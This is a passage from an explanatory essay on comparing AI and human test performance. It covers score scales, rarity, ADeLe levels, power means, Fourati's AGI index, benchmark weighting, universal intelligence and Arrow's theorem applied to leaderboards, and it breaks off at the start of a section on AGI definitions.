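Decathlon scoring tables convert seconds in the 100 metres and metres in the javelin into points so that they can be added. Test scores also need converting to a common scale, though this is less obvious because they often look alike. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average over the five professional benchmarks counts one percentage point on tax questions the same as one on court cases. But the three models compared there differed by at most 1.3 points on tax questions and by up to 3.9 on court cases, so court cases had three times as much influence on the models' order.

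The unit matters only when someone adds or averages scores, since rescaling a test can't change which profile dominates another.

### Four scales and three test takers

Suppose people average 50 on each of two tests, and their scores follow the normal curve with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 on Test 1 and 25 on Test 2. A person scores 70 and 75, machine M1 scores 60 and 90, and machine M2 scores 80 and 50. There are at least four ways to total their scores:

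- Raw points: add the marks.
- Standard deviations: subtract 50 from each score, divide by that test's SD, and add.
- Percentiles: add the percentages of people who score lower.
- Rarity: take the share of people who do at least as well, and use −log₁₀ of that share. One in 10 becomes 1, one in 100 becomes 2 and one in 1,000 becomes 3.

| Scale | Person | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 70 + 75 = 145 | 60 + 90 = **150** | 80 + 50 = 130 |
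| Standard deviations | 2 + 1 = **3** | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 | 3 + 0 = **3** |
| Percentiles | 97.7 + 84.1 = **181.8** | 84.1 + 94.5 = 178.6 | 99.9 + 50.0 = 149.9 |
| Rarity | 1.64 + 0.80 = 2.44 | 0.80 + 1.26 = 2.06 | 2.87 + 0.30 = **3.17** |

All four rows use the same six scores, but each gives a different result. M1 wins on raw points, the person wins on percentiles, M2 wins on rarity, and the person and M2 tie in standard deviations.

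Adding raw points favours whoever does well on the test with the wider spread. A lead of one SD is 25 points on Test 2 but only 10 on Test 1, so it counts two and a half times as much on Test 2. This extra weight comes only from how the tests are marked, though someone might have a separate, good reason to weight Test 2 more heavily.

Standard deviations count every step away from the average equally, while percentiles count how many people each step overtakes. Because most people are near the middle, going from the average to 1 SD above it gains 34 percentile points, but going from 2 to 3 SDs above it gains only about 2. Percentiles therefore reward being good at everything. M2's outstanding result on Test 1 gives it almost no advantage over the person, and its ordinary result on Test 2 lowers its score a lot.

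Rarity does the reverse. Going from 2 to 3 SDs adds 1.23, while going from the average to 1 SD adds only 0.50, so one exceptional score can make up for a mediocre one. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the shares. The person's results are one in 44 and one in 6.3, which multiply to about one in 277, and M2's multiply to about one in 1,480. If the two tests were unrelated, these products would be the shares of people who do at least as well on both.

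Every scale except raw points also depends on who took the tests. If people's scores on Test 1 had varied less, with an SD of 8, M2 would beat the person by 3.75 SDs to 3.5.

### Beyond the human range

Percentiles stop at 100. Stockfish outperforms 100% of people at chess, and so would a program 500 rating points weaker. A percentile can therefore show that a machine has passed everyone, but not by how much or whether it is still improving.

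Tests often have a maximum score, which limits how many standard deviations above the mean anyone can get. If both tests in the example have a maximum of 100, full marks are 5 SDs above the mean on Test 1 but only 2 on Test 2, a level that one person in 44 reaches. A machine with full marks on both would look far more superhuman on Test 1, purely because that test leaves more room above the mean. On metrics without a maximum, a few enormous scores can dominate the average, as they did with the Atari world records.

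Rarity can't be measured directly when nobody does as well as the machine, because the share of people who do is zero, and zero has no logarithm. With about eight billion people alive, the highest rarity anyone could count directly is 9.9. Higher figures have to come from extending a curve past the data, and the choice of curve can matter enormously. If a machine is 10 SDs above the human average, the normal curve implies that one person in 10²³ would reach its level. The logistic curve, a similar bell shape with slightly fatter tails, implies one in 75 million, or about a hundred people alive today. At 2 SDs the two curves give 2.3% and 2.6%, which are too close to distinguish with a sample of a few hundred people.

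### Eighteen scales for people and machines

One way around this is to define levels by what a task demands, and then find out how many people can meet each level. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does the first part with a system called ADeLe, which has 18 scales. Eleven are for abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five are for fields of knowledge, and two are for other things that make a task hard, namely how unusual it is (atypicality) and how long it takes a competent person (volume).

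Each scale has written descriptions of levels from 0 to "5+". For example, the classic question of where Sally will look for her marble after someone has moved it while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters.

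A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, measured only on questions where no other demand has a higher level. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B reached 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. Researchers can later add questions at level 7 or 8 without much effect on older systems' scores, so the scales can still measure machines that surpass people.

The levels are also meant to indicate how many people can solve a question. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, which is one in 100 at level 3. Zhou and colleagues got this rule from the knowledge scales, whose levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study, and then extended it to the other scales. Nobody had checked whether the share of people who can solve a question falls as fast with each level on the comprehension scale as on a knowledge scale.

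### Estimating what the world can do

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, attempt that check. They define a question's difficulty as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the step size. This is the rarity scale with an adjustable base. If B is 10, each level up leaves a tenth as many people who succeed.

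They collected text-only questions for which human success rates were already public:

| Source | Questions | People |
|---|---|---|
| PISA, 2009 | 64 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries |
| TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science, 2003 and 2011 | 300 | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 |
| ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests | 25 | Two large international samples, average age about 25, and two small ones |
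| UK Biobank, a health study | 13 | 168,415 British adults, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for language models | 401 | 189 residents of the US and UK |

None of these groups resembles the world's population, so Romero and colleagues used language models to estimate how people worldwide would perform. In one PISA question, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, and 19% succeeded. The researchers gave each model the question, the 19% and a description of the pupils, and had it estimate what percentage of all people would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and so on. They used five models and 27 wordings of each prompt.

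No one has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so the estimates can't be checked directly. The researchers instead tested the models on a smaller leap. They gave them the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or one country's pupils, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which was known. A useful comparison is the error from making no adjustment at all and simply assuming that the full sample does as well as the subgroup:

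| Test | Average error of the five models (percentage points) | Error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 | 6.8 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 | – |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 | 12.9 |

The models clearly helped on ICAR, but on TIMSS three of the five did worse than no adjustment, and the other two improved on it by less than a point. All five were also worse at ranking the TIMSS questions by difficulty. Their estimates correlated at 0.53 to 0.71 with the true rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted estimates. The two sets of averages cover somewhat different groups, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the models helped on TIMSS.

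### Steps of very different sizes

To find the step size for an ability, Romero and colleagues kept only the questions that demanded that ability at least as much as any other. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each ADeLe level and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the line rises by m powers of ten per level, the step size is 10^m.

| Ability | Step size | Drop in successful people over two levels | Fit of the line (R², from 0 to 1) |
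|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1,020-fold | 0.65 |
| Attention | 17 | 295-fold | 0.86 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45-fold | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold | 0.77 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3-fold | 0.57 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6-fold | 0.43 |

These differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose a machine is two levels ahead of a person on comprehension and one level behind on volume. If we count levels, the machine is one ahead overall. On the common scale, its comprehension lead is 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 and its volume deficit is 1.50, so it is 1.10 behind. The paper also reports that, once the scales are comparable, current AI systems stand higher relative to people on knowledge than on other abilities.

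The common scale is also less sensitive than percentiles to who is counted in the population. The world's population includes babies and people with severe cognitive decline, which might make "human level" too easy to reach. If these people would fail every question, including them multiplies every success rate by the same fraction, which shifts all the difficulties by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

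### What rests on the models' guesses

The exact step sizes are not very reliable because each line is fitted to at most five averages. For understanding other minds, the line slopes the wrong way, which would mean that more people can solve the harder questions. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of examples.

The models' world estimates also differ. On TIMSS, the paper reports an average error of 9 points for the estimates of DeepSeek v3.1 and 43 to 45 points for those of the other four models. Since nobody knows the true figures, these errors presumably measure how far each model's estimates were from the pupils' success rates. If so, and if all the models rated the same questions, DeepSeek's estimates were on average at least 34 points away from each of the others'.

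Even the small errors on ICAR are less reassuring than they look, because a logarithm magnifies errors in low success rates. An error of three percentage points hardly matters when half of people succeed. When 1% succeed, the same error could turn one person in 100 into one in 25, a difference of 0.6 of a level at base 10. The data also contain little direct evidence about questions that few people answer correctly. ReliabilityBench supplied half of the questions, and 189 people are too few to measure a success rate of one in 1,000. All the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple choice, and someone guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time.

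The guesses are also least accurate for much of the population they are meant to represent. When Romero and colleagues grouped countries by how well the models had done on TIMSS, the correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

Romero and colleagues expect better models to narrow these gaps, but *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested more than 20 models on predicting which questions students find hard and found that larger models were not reliably better. The models agreed with one another more than with the students, so averaging several of them may not remove the error. Romero and colleagues' task is easier, though, because they give the model a real success rate as a starting point.

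Even with perfect estimates, the scale would measure how rare it is to solve a question, not how rare it is to be as good as the machine. Imagine 100 questions, each of which 1% of people can solve, and a machine that solves 50 of them. If the same 1% of people can solve all 100, the machine beats 99% of people and loses to the rest. If a different 1% can solve each question, as might happen with specialist knowledge, a typical person solves one and the machine probably beats everybody. The machine gets the same level in both cases. This is another comparison with a composite human, because the scale sets its standard question by question and different people may meet it each time.

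### Does a test measure the same thing in a machine?

All of these scales assume that a score means the same for a machine as for a person. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. In the simplest model, a score on question i is

aᵢ + bᵢ × ability + noise

and the test is invariant if aᵢ and bᵢ are the same in both groups, so that a person and a machine of equal ability can expect equal scores on every question. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, calls this a necessary condition for comparing two populations and holds that human tests don't meet it for language models. Its worked example is a personality test, though, where the case is easiest to make. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tended to agree both with a statement and with its opposite.

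For ability tests, researchers can check whether people and machines find the same questions hard. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models questions about which of two explanations best fits a short story. The share of people who answered a question correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that did. On questions that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people scored 48.7%, about the same as guessing. The models also tended to reason at greater length on the questions that took people longer. MIT News reports a similar result from an earlier study by de Varda and colleagues, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match of this kind on tasks with made-up words.

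Other results suggest that the questions people find hard are often not the ones models find hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most datasets between difficulty for models and human measures of difficulty, such as expert ratings. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while models scored close to chance on unfamiliar topics even when the questions were for beginners. Only five people took part, but the pattern would fit if difficulty for a model depends mainly on how much text about the topic was in its training data. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed easy words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in a spelling puzzle.

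Difficulty is probably partly shared between people and models, to a degree that depends on the task. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts had missed.

Equal scores can also come from different methods. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested people and AI models on 480 grid puzzles, similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but simpler, and asked for the rule behind each answer. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% when the grids were written out as numbers, and people who saw pictures solved 73.0%. But the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so the models' scores overstated what they had grasped.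 For example, one puzzle called for removing the top and bottom objects, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. That rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. When the models saw pictures, their scores understated what they had grasped. Without tools, o3 solved about 6%, although many of the models' rules were right. These models are now old, but a higher score from a newer one wouldn't by itself show which method it used.

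The pattern of scores across tests gives only weak evidence either way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks, more than the general factor typically accounts for among people. This factor could be something like general intelligence, or it could reflect that some models are much larger and better trained than others, which would raise all their scores together.

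How much invariance matters depends on the claim. The claim that only one person in 1,000 could have solved a question is about people, and it holds however the machine found the answer. An employer with thousands of similar questions can rely on it. But someone who learns that a job applicant solved the question will also assume that she can do easier work in the same field. That assumption needs separate evidence for a model that misses "papa" but solves puzzles no human tester could.

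## Combining metrics into one score

An aggregate score gives every person and every machine one number, so nobody has to build a reference profile. "The best human" is then a real person, the one with the highest score. But the score doesn't show how anyone did on each metric. In the earlier example, the AI's average of 76.7 beats Chi's 75.0, but those averages don't show that the AI is 15 points behind on Test 3.

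*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes judging AI models by generality, defined as expected performance over a range of tasks. But it notes that two systems can have the same mean when one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest ones. Researchers can't predict from the mean which system will do better when the mix of tasks changes, so the paper also proposes looking at how quickly success falls as tasks get harder.

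### One family of averages

The arithmetic mean is only one way to average. Mathematicians place it in a family with a single adjustable number, p. For n scores, the mean is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Four members of the family matter here:

- p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average.
- As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root.
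- p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which divides n by the sum of 1/score.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the minimum, the lowest score in the profile.

For scores of 80 and 20, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 40, the harmonic mean is 32 and the minimum is 20. These are power means with successively lower exponents p. All four give the same result when the scores are equal. When the scores differ, a lower p gives a lower result because it lets high scores compensate less for low ones.

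| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (95, 60, 55) | 70.0 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55 |
| Ben (60, 95, 50) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 63.6 | 50 |
| Chi (75, 75, 75) | 75.0 | **75.0** | **75.0** | **75** |
| AI (85, 85, 60) | **76.7** | **75.7** | 74.6 | 60 |

The AI beats Chi on the arithmetic and geometric means and loses on the other two. Chi leads when p is below about −0.65.

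The formula also gives the number of points on one test that offset a point lost on another. The AI scores 85 on Test 1 and 60 on Test 3. For small changes, it needs to gain (85/60)^(1−p) points on Test 1 to offset each point lost on Test 3. That is 1 point under the arithmetic mean, 1.4 under the geometric and 2 under the harmonic. Under the minimum, no gain on Test 1 can offset the loss.

### Fourati's index

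*A Definition of AGI* scores an AI from 0 to 100 in each of ten domains and takes the arithmetic mean. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that this lets exceptional performance in one domain hide a complete failure in another. He argues that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest often limits what the whole system can do.

His remedy is to compute M_p for every p from −1 to 1 and average the results:

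index = ½ × ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

Because a single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, he first replaces any score below a tiny floor, 10⁻⁶, with the floor itself. These are his results:

| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| M_p at p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Combined index | 7 | 24 |

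GPT-5 scores above 50 out of 100 by the arithmetic mean but below 25 by the index. Fourati thinks the lower figure is more realistic, partly because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% and 18% at two settings. This is weak support, because there is no particular reason for a percentage of puzzles solved to match an average over ten abilities.

There is a bigger problem with the zeros. GPT-5's ten scores were 90 for general knowledge, 100 for reading and writing, 100 for mathematics, 70 for reasoning, 50 for working memory, 0 for storing long-term memories, 40 for retrieving them, 40 for vision, 60 for hearing and 30 for speed. With a zero among them, the geometric mean depends on the floor. Recomputing the results with other floors gives:

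| Floor, as a share of full marks | GPT-5, geometric mean | GPT-4, geometric mean | GPT-5, combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 39 | 9 | 36 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 16 | 0.2 | 24 |
| 10⁻¹² | 4 | 0.001 | 23 |

GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 therefore depends mostly on the choice of floor. (Fourati writes his formula for scores from 0 to 100. On that scale a floor of 10⁻⁶ would give 10, so the published figure implies a scale from 0 to 1.) The measured progress between the two models looks even more arbitrary. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 4 times GPT-4's with the highest floor, 67 times with the middle one and over 4,000 times with the lowest. The ratio varies this much because GPT-4 had four zeros.

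Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect. A test with 100 questions can't detect anything below 1%, so a floor of 1% seems easier to defend than one in a million. Using 1% would raise GPT-5's index from 24 to 36.

Lowering the floor changes the combined index less than it changes the geometric mean, but the index still depends heavily on whether any score is zero. With Fourati's floor, a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get about 38, despite an arithmetic mean of 90. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30 for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61, up 3 points, and its index about 55, up 31.

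Such a large reward for fixing one weakness might be right if that weakness limits everything else, which depends on the job. A system that can't store memories will struggle as a long-term assistant, but it may still translate a letter well, and a harness that lets it keep notes can partly compensate.

Strict averages are also sensitive to how abilities are grouped. If storing and retrieving memories formed a single domain, GPT-5 would have scored 20 in it and would have had no zeros. The geometric mean of its nine domain scores would then be 55, more than triple the result with ten domains, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 62. Grouping can also hide weaknesses. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning is a weighted average that includes a zero for adapting to new rules, and Fourati shows that a weighted geometric mean would cut it to 19.

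The choice of mean still matters when nobody scores zero. Fourati lists the results of four models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5), but Claude has a higher geometric mean (42.3 to 39.7), largely because GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on a test of reading computer screens and Claude scored 36.2. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive to low scores, and here it depends mainly on a set of contest problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0 and Claude 1.6. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6, its harmonic mean would have been 14.2 instead of 10.8.

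The geometric mean is justified only when scores are well above zero and people chose how to group the metrics before seeing the results. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive to scores near zero and to the choice of grouping, but it assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere, which is rarely true.

### Equal weights, but for what?

Each of these means can also give some metrics more weight than others. Most benchmarks weight every metric equally, but this isn't neutral, because someone still has to decide what counts as one metric.

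In *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025), this decision changes whether people or machines come first. *HUME* compares people with 13 embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tasks were sorting texts into categories, grouping related texts, ranking search results by relevance and judging how similar two sentences are. Across several languages, these tasks gave 26 results per contestant.

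People ranked fourth, with an average of 77.6 against 80.1 for the best model, but they were far ahead on some tasks. In sorting Arabic texts, people scored 95.0 and the best model 77.5. In judging the similarity of Arabic sentences, people scored 67.5 and the best model 40.9. The paper's table has 14 groups of results, one for each combination of task and language. People are first in four of these, although the number in the caption is five.

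Each English group contains four datasets and every other group contains one. Averaging over the datasets therefore gives English 16 of the 26 shares. Averaging over the groups gives it 4 of 14, and the order reverses:

| What counts equally | Weight on English | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 26 results | 62% | 77.6 (fourth) | 80.1 |
| Each of the 14 groups | 29% | 78.2 (first) | 73.4 |

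If the groups count equally within English and within the other languages, people come first whenever English has less than about 51% of the weight. Neither average is correct in general, because someone building a search engine for English readers should give English more weight than that, and someone building one for Arabic readers should not.

The "human" scores in this comparison also come from several people. Two people did each English task, and one person who knew the relevant language did each of the others. The samples were small, usually 20 to 50 items per task. Some tasks also had no agreed answer. When two people grouped scientific papers by topic, their groupings agreed no better than chance would predict. A model that scores higher than people on such a task may only have learned the habits of whoever labelled the data, but the result counts as much as any other.

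Weighting every test equally can count one ability several times. If four of ten tests measure nearly the same skill, that skill gets 40% of the total weight. A benchmark's named categories don't reliably show how many separate abilities it measures. *BenchScope* (2026) estimated the number of independent signals in each of 12 benchmarks and found essentially no correlation (−0.04) with the number of categories in the benchmark's documentation. This finding is rough because the sample is small.

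Averaging task results within a benchmark can hide differences between systems, even before anyone decides how to weight the benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 combinations of model and harness. A single factor accounted for 67.1% of the variation in their benchmark scores, but only 32.0% of the variation in their results on 5,896 individual tasks. Averaging therefore makes the systems look much more like better and worse versions of one another.

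### Letting each contestant choose the weights

Data envelopment analysis avoids arguments about weights by giving each contestant the weights that suit it best. The method is used to compare organisations such as schools and hospitals. In that use it also takes account of the staff and money each one has, but it can be applied to test scores alone.

1. Pick a contestant and any set of non-negative weights.
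2. Compute everyone's weighted average with those weights.
3. Divide the contestant's average by the highest one.
4. Search for the weights that make this ratio as large as possible. The result is the contestant's score, with a maximum of 100%.

Ana gets 100% by putting all the weight on Test 1, Ben by putting it all on Test 2, and Chi by putting it all on Test 3. The AI gets 100% with equal weights. Dev, who scored 70 on every test, gets only 93%, because with any weights his average is 70 and Chi's is 75.

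A contestant that scores below 100% loses even under the weights most favorable to it, which is strong evidence against it. A score of 100% is only weak evidence in its favor, because it shows that the contestant is first, or tied for first, under some weights. That score also becomes easier to get as more tests are added, as does a place on the frontier.

Limits on the weights restore some of the information, but someone has to choose those limits. With the earlier minimum weight of 30% per test, Ana falls to 94% and Ben to 92%, while the AI and Chi stay at 100%.

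### A weighted sum over every computable environment

A more ambitious proposal is to include every possible test and let mathematics set the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which can be a person or a program, takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Almost any game or exam fits this description. The agent's score is

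Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

An environment's weight halves with each additional bit in its description, so one with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will do well in simple environments, so these count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects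 Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way.

Legg and Hutter's definition needs no human baseline, because the score is "independent of the performance of other possible agents". Deep Blue, the chess computer, would score very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and takes a fairly long program to describe. A simple program that remembers which actions led to reward would score higher. It is unclear where a person would rank, but Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

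Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the simpler ones, at or below 100 bits, determine almost the entire score.

The more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. The definition measures length on a fixed "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer. Switching to another machine changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This is harmless for many purposes, but here each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a ten-bit change alters the weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents is rated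 more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. In one possible environment, an agent that goes left first gets the full reward and an agent that goes right first gets nothing, whatever either does later. A valid set of weights can put 99.9% of the total on this environment and share the other 0.1% among the rest in their usual proportions. Every agent that goes left first then scores above 0.999, and every agent that goes right first scores below 0.001, however well it would do elsewhere. A reference machine produces such weights if it has very short programs for this environment and adds about ten bits to every ordinary program.

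The same trick works for any agent a computer could run. Leike and Hutter prove that some choice of machine brings the agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if the agent does nothing. They also prove that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest score on a given machine, can score almost zero on another machine while other agents score almost 1.

Such machines are contrived and nobody would choose them, but ruling them out requires a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a generally accepted one. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt from 2010 that weighted machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial answer, which is that any class of machines with desirable properties would have to exclude arbitrary reweighting. So Legg and Hutter's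 measure removes the need to choose tests, but someone still has to choose the weights. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats their measure as one member of a large class, with a different measure for every set of non-negative weights.

Without weights, no agent can be ranked above another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other in this setting. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's, and another does the opposite. This is the extreme case of what happens with long lists of tests, where almost everyone reaches the frontier.

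### Metrics as voters

All these methods use the size of each score, which requires a common scale. If there isn't one, a cautious alternative is to use only the order of the contestants on each metric. Each metric is then like a ballot that ranks the contestants, and the obvious rule is that whoever wins on more metrics is better.

This rule can go round in circles. Suppose two people, A and B, and a machine take three tests:

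| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70.0 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 60 | 76.7 |
| Machine | 70 | 80 | 95 | 81.7 |

A beats B on Tests 1 and 3, B beats the machine on Tests 1 and 2, and the machine beats A on Tests 2 and 3. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so none of the three is best. A company could announce that its machine had beaten A, who had beaten B, without mentioning that B beats the machine.

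The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer rule fully solves the problem. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, restate his theorem for benchmarks. With at least three contestants and at least two metrics, no rule that turns the separate rankings into an overall one can meet all these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, with no cycles.
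- If one contestant beats another on every metric, it also ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two contestants depends only on their order on each metric, and not on how anyone else did.
- No single metric always decides the result.

Comparable scales relax the fourth condition by letting the size of a lead count as well as its direction. The machine has the highest average in the table, although it loses to B on two of the three tests, because its 35-point lead on Test 3 outweighs two 10-point deficits. If the machine had scored 61 on Test 3, it would still have beaten B on that test, but its average would have been 70.3, below B's.

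Using numerical scores instead of rankings doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility result. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) mentions a 1970 version of the problem, by the economist Amartya Sen, that starts from scores. If anyone may stretch or shift each test's scale separately, a 35-point lead on one test can't be compared with a 10-point deficit on another, and the impossibility still holds.

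Many AI leaderboards use only rankings and avoid cycles by computing a win rate, the share of contests against other models that a model wins across all tasks. The cost is that a newcomer can change the order of models that were already there. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three models and nine tasks:

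| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after a fourth model joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 are tied at first, with 10 wins each. Adding model 4 puts model 2 ahead, with 19 wins to model 1's 16 (the paper prints 17, apparently by mistake), even though the first three models stay in the same order relative to each other on every task. Adding a third contestant to a comparison between a person and an AI could similarly determine which comes out ahead.

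Zhang and Hardt then measured how unstable real benchmarks are. For each of 11 benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for those that would most change the order of the top fifth if added. In more than half of the benchmarks, these additions could move at least one top model by half the length of the list or more.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced a share of each task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as reducing the task's weight. They again searched for the combination of shares that disrupted the ranking most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard with six very different tasks, it reversed the order of 54% of all pairs of models. On SuperGLUE, whose eight language tasks are more alike, it reversed 12%. In these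 worst cases, a task could lose 99% or more of its weight. When every task kept at least half of its weight, the figure for OpenLLM was 13%.

The correlation between instability and disagreement among the tasks was 0.96 across the seven benchmarks and three artificial ones, and 0.61 for the benchmarks that use win rates. A benchmark can therefore be stable because its tasks are nearly the same. Comparisons of people with AI are designed to cover varied abilities, so their totals depend especially heavily on the weights.

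Cycles also occur in real data, though less often than Arrow's theorem might suggest. Gordienko and colleagues examined 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, treating accuracy, speed and output length as voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics. They searched through combinations of metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But across all sets of models and metrics they tried, counting wins gave a consistent ranking 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

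Consistency depended on the metrics. Three measures of accuracy never produced a cycle, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency produced a consistent ranking 80.84% of the time. With an odd number of metrics, the ranking is guaranteed to be consistent if the contestants can be placed on a single line, for example from small models to large ones, so that they rank lower on each metric the further they are from that metric's best point on the line. Sets of human specialists may often fail this condition, since there is no obvious line on which to place a chess champion, a novelist and a sprinter.

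When counting wins gives no full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one contestant still beats all the others. If none does, they report a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Of 80 datasets from the machine learning collection OpenML, 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. In the three-test example above, the shortlist would contain A, B and the machine.

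## Definitions that use a typical or proficient person as the standard

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Whether they were right depends partly on which people an AI has to match. Several prominent definitions use a typical or proficient person as the standard rather than the best person, although few people, if any, are proficient at everything.

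### A well-educated adult in ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100 points count as AGI. These are the scores it gives two OpenAI models:

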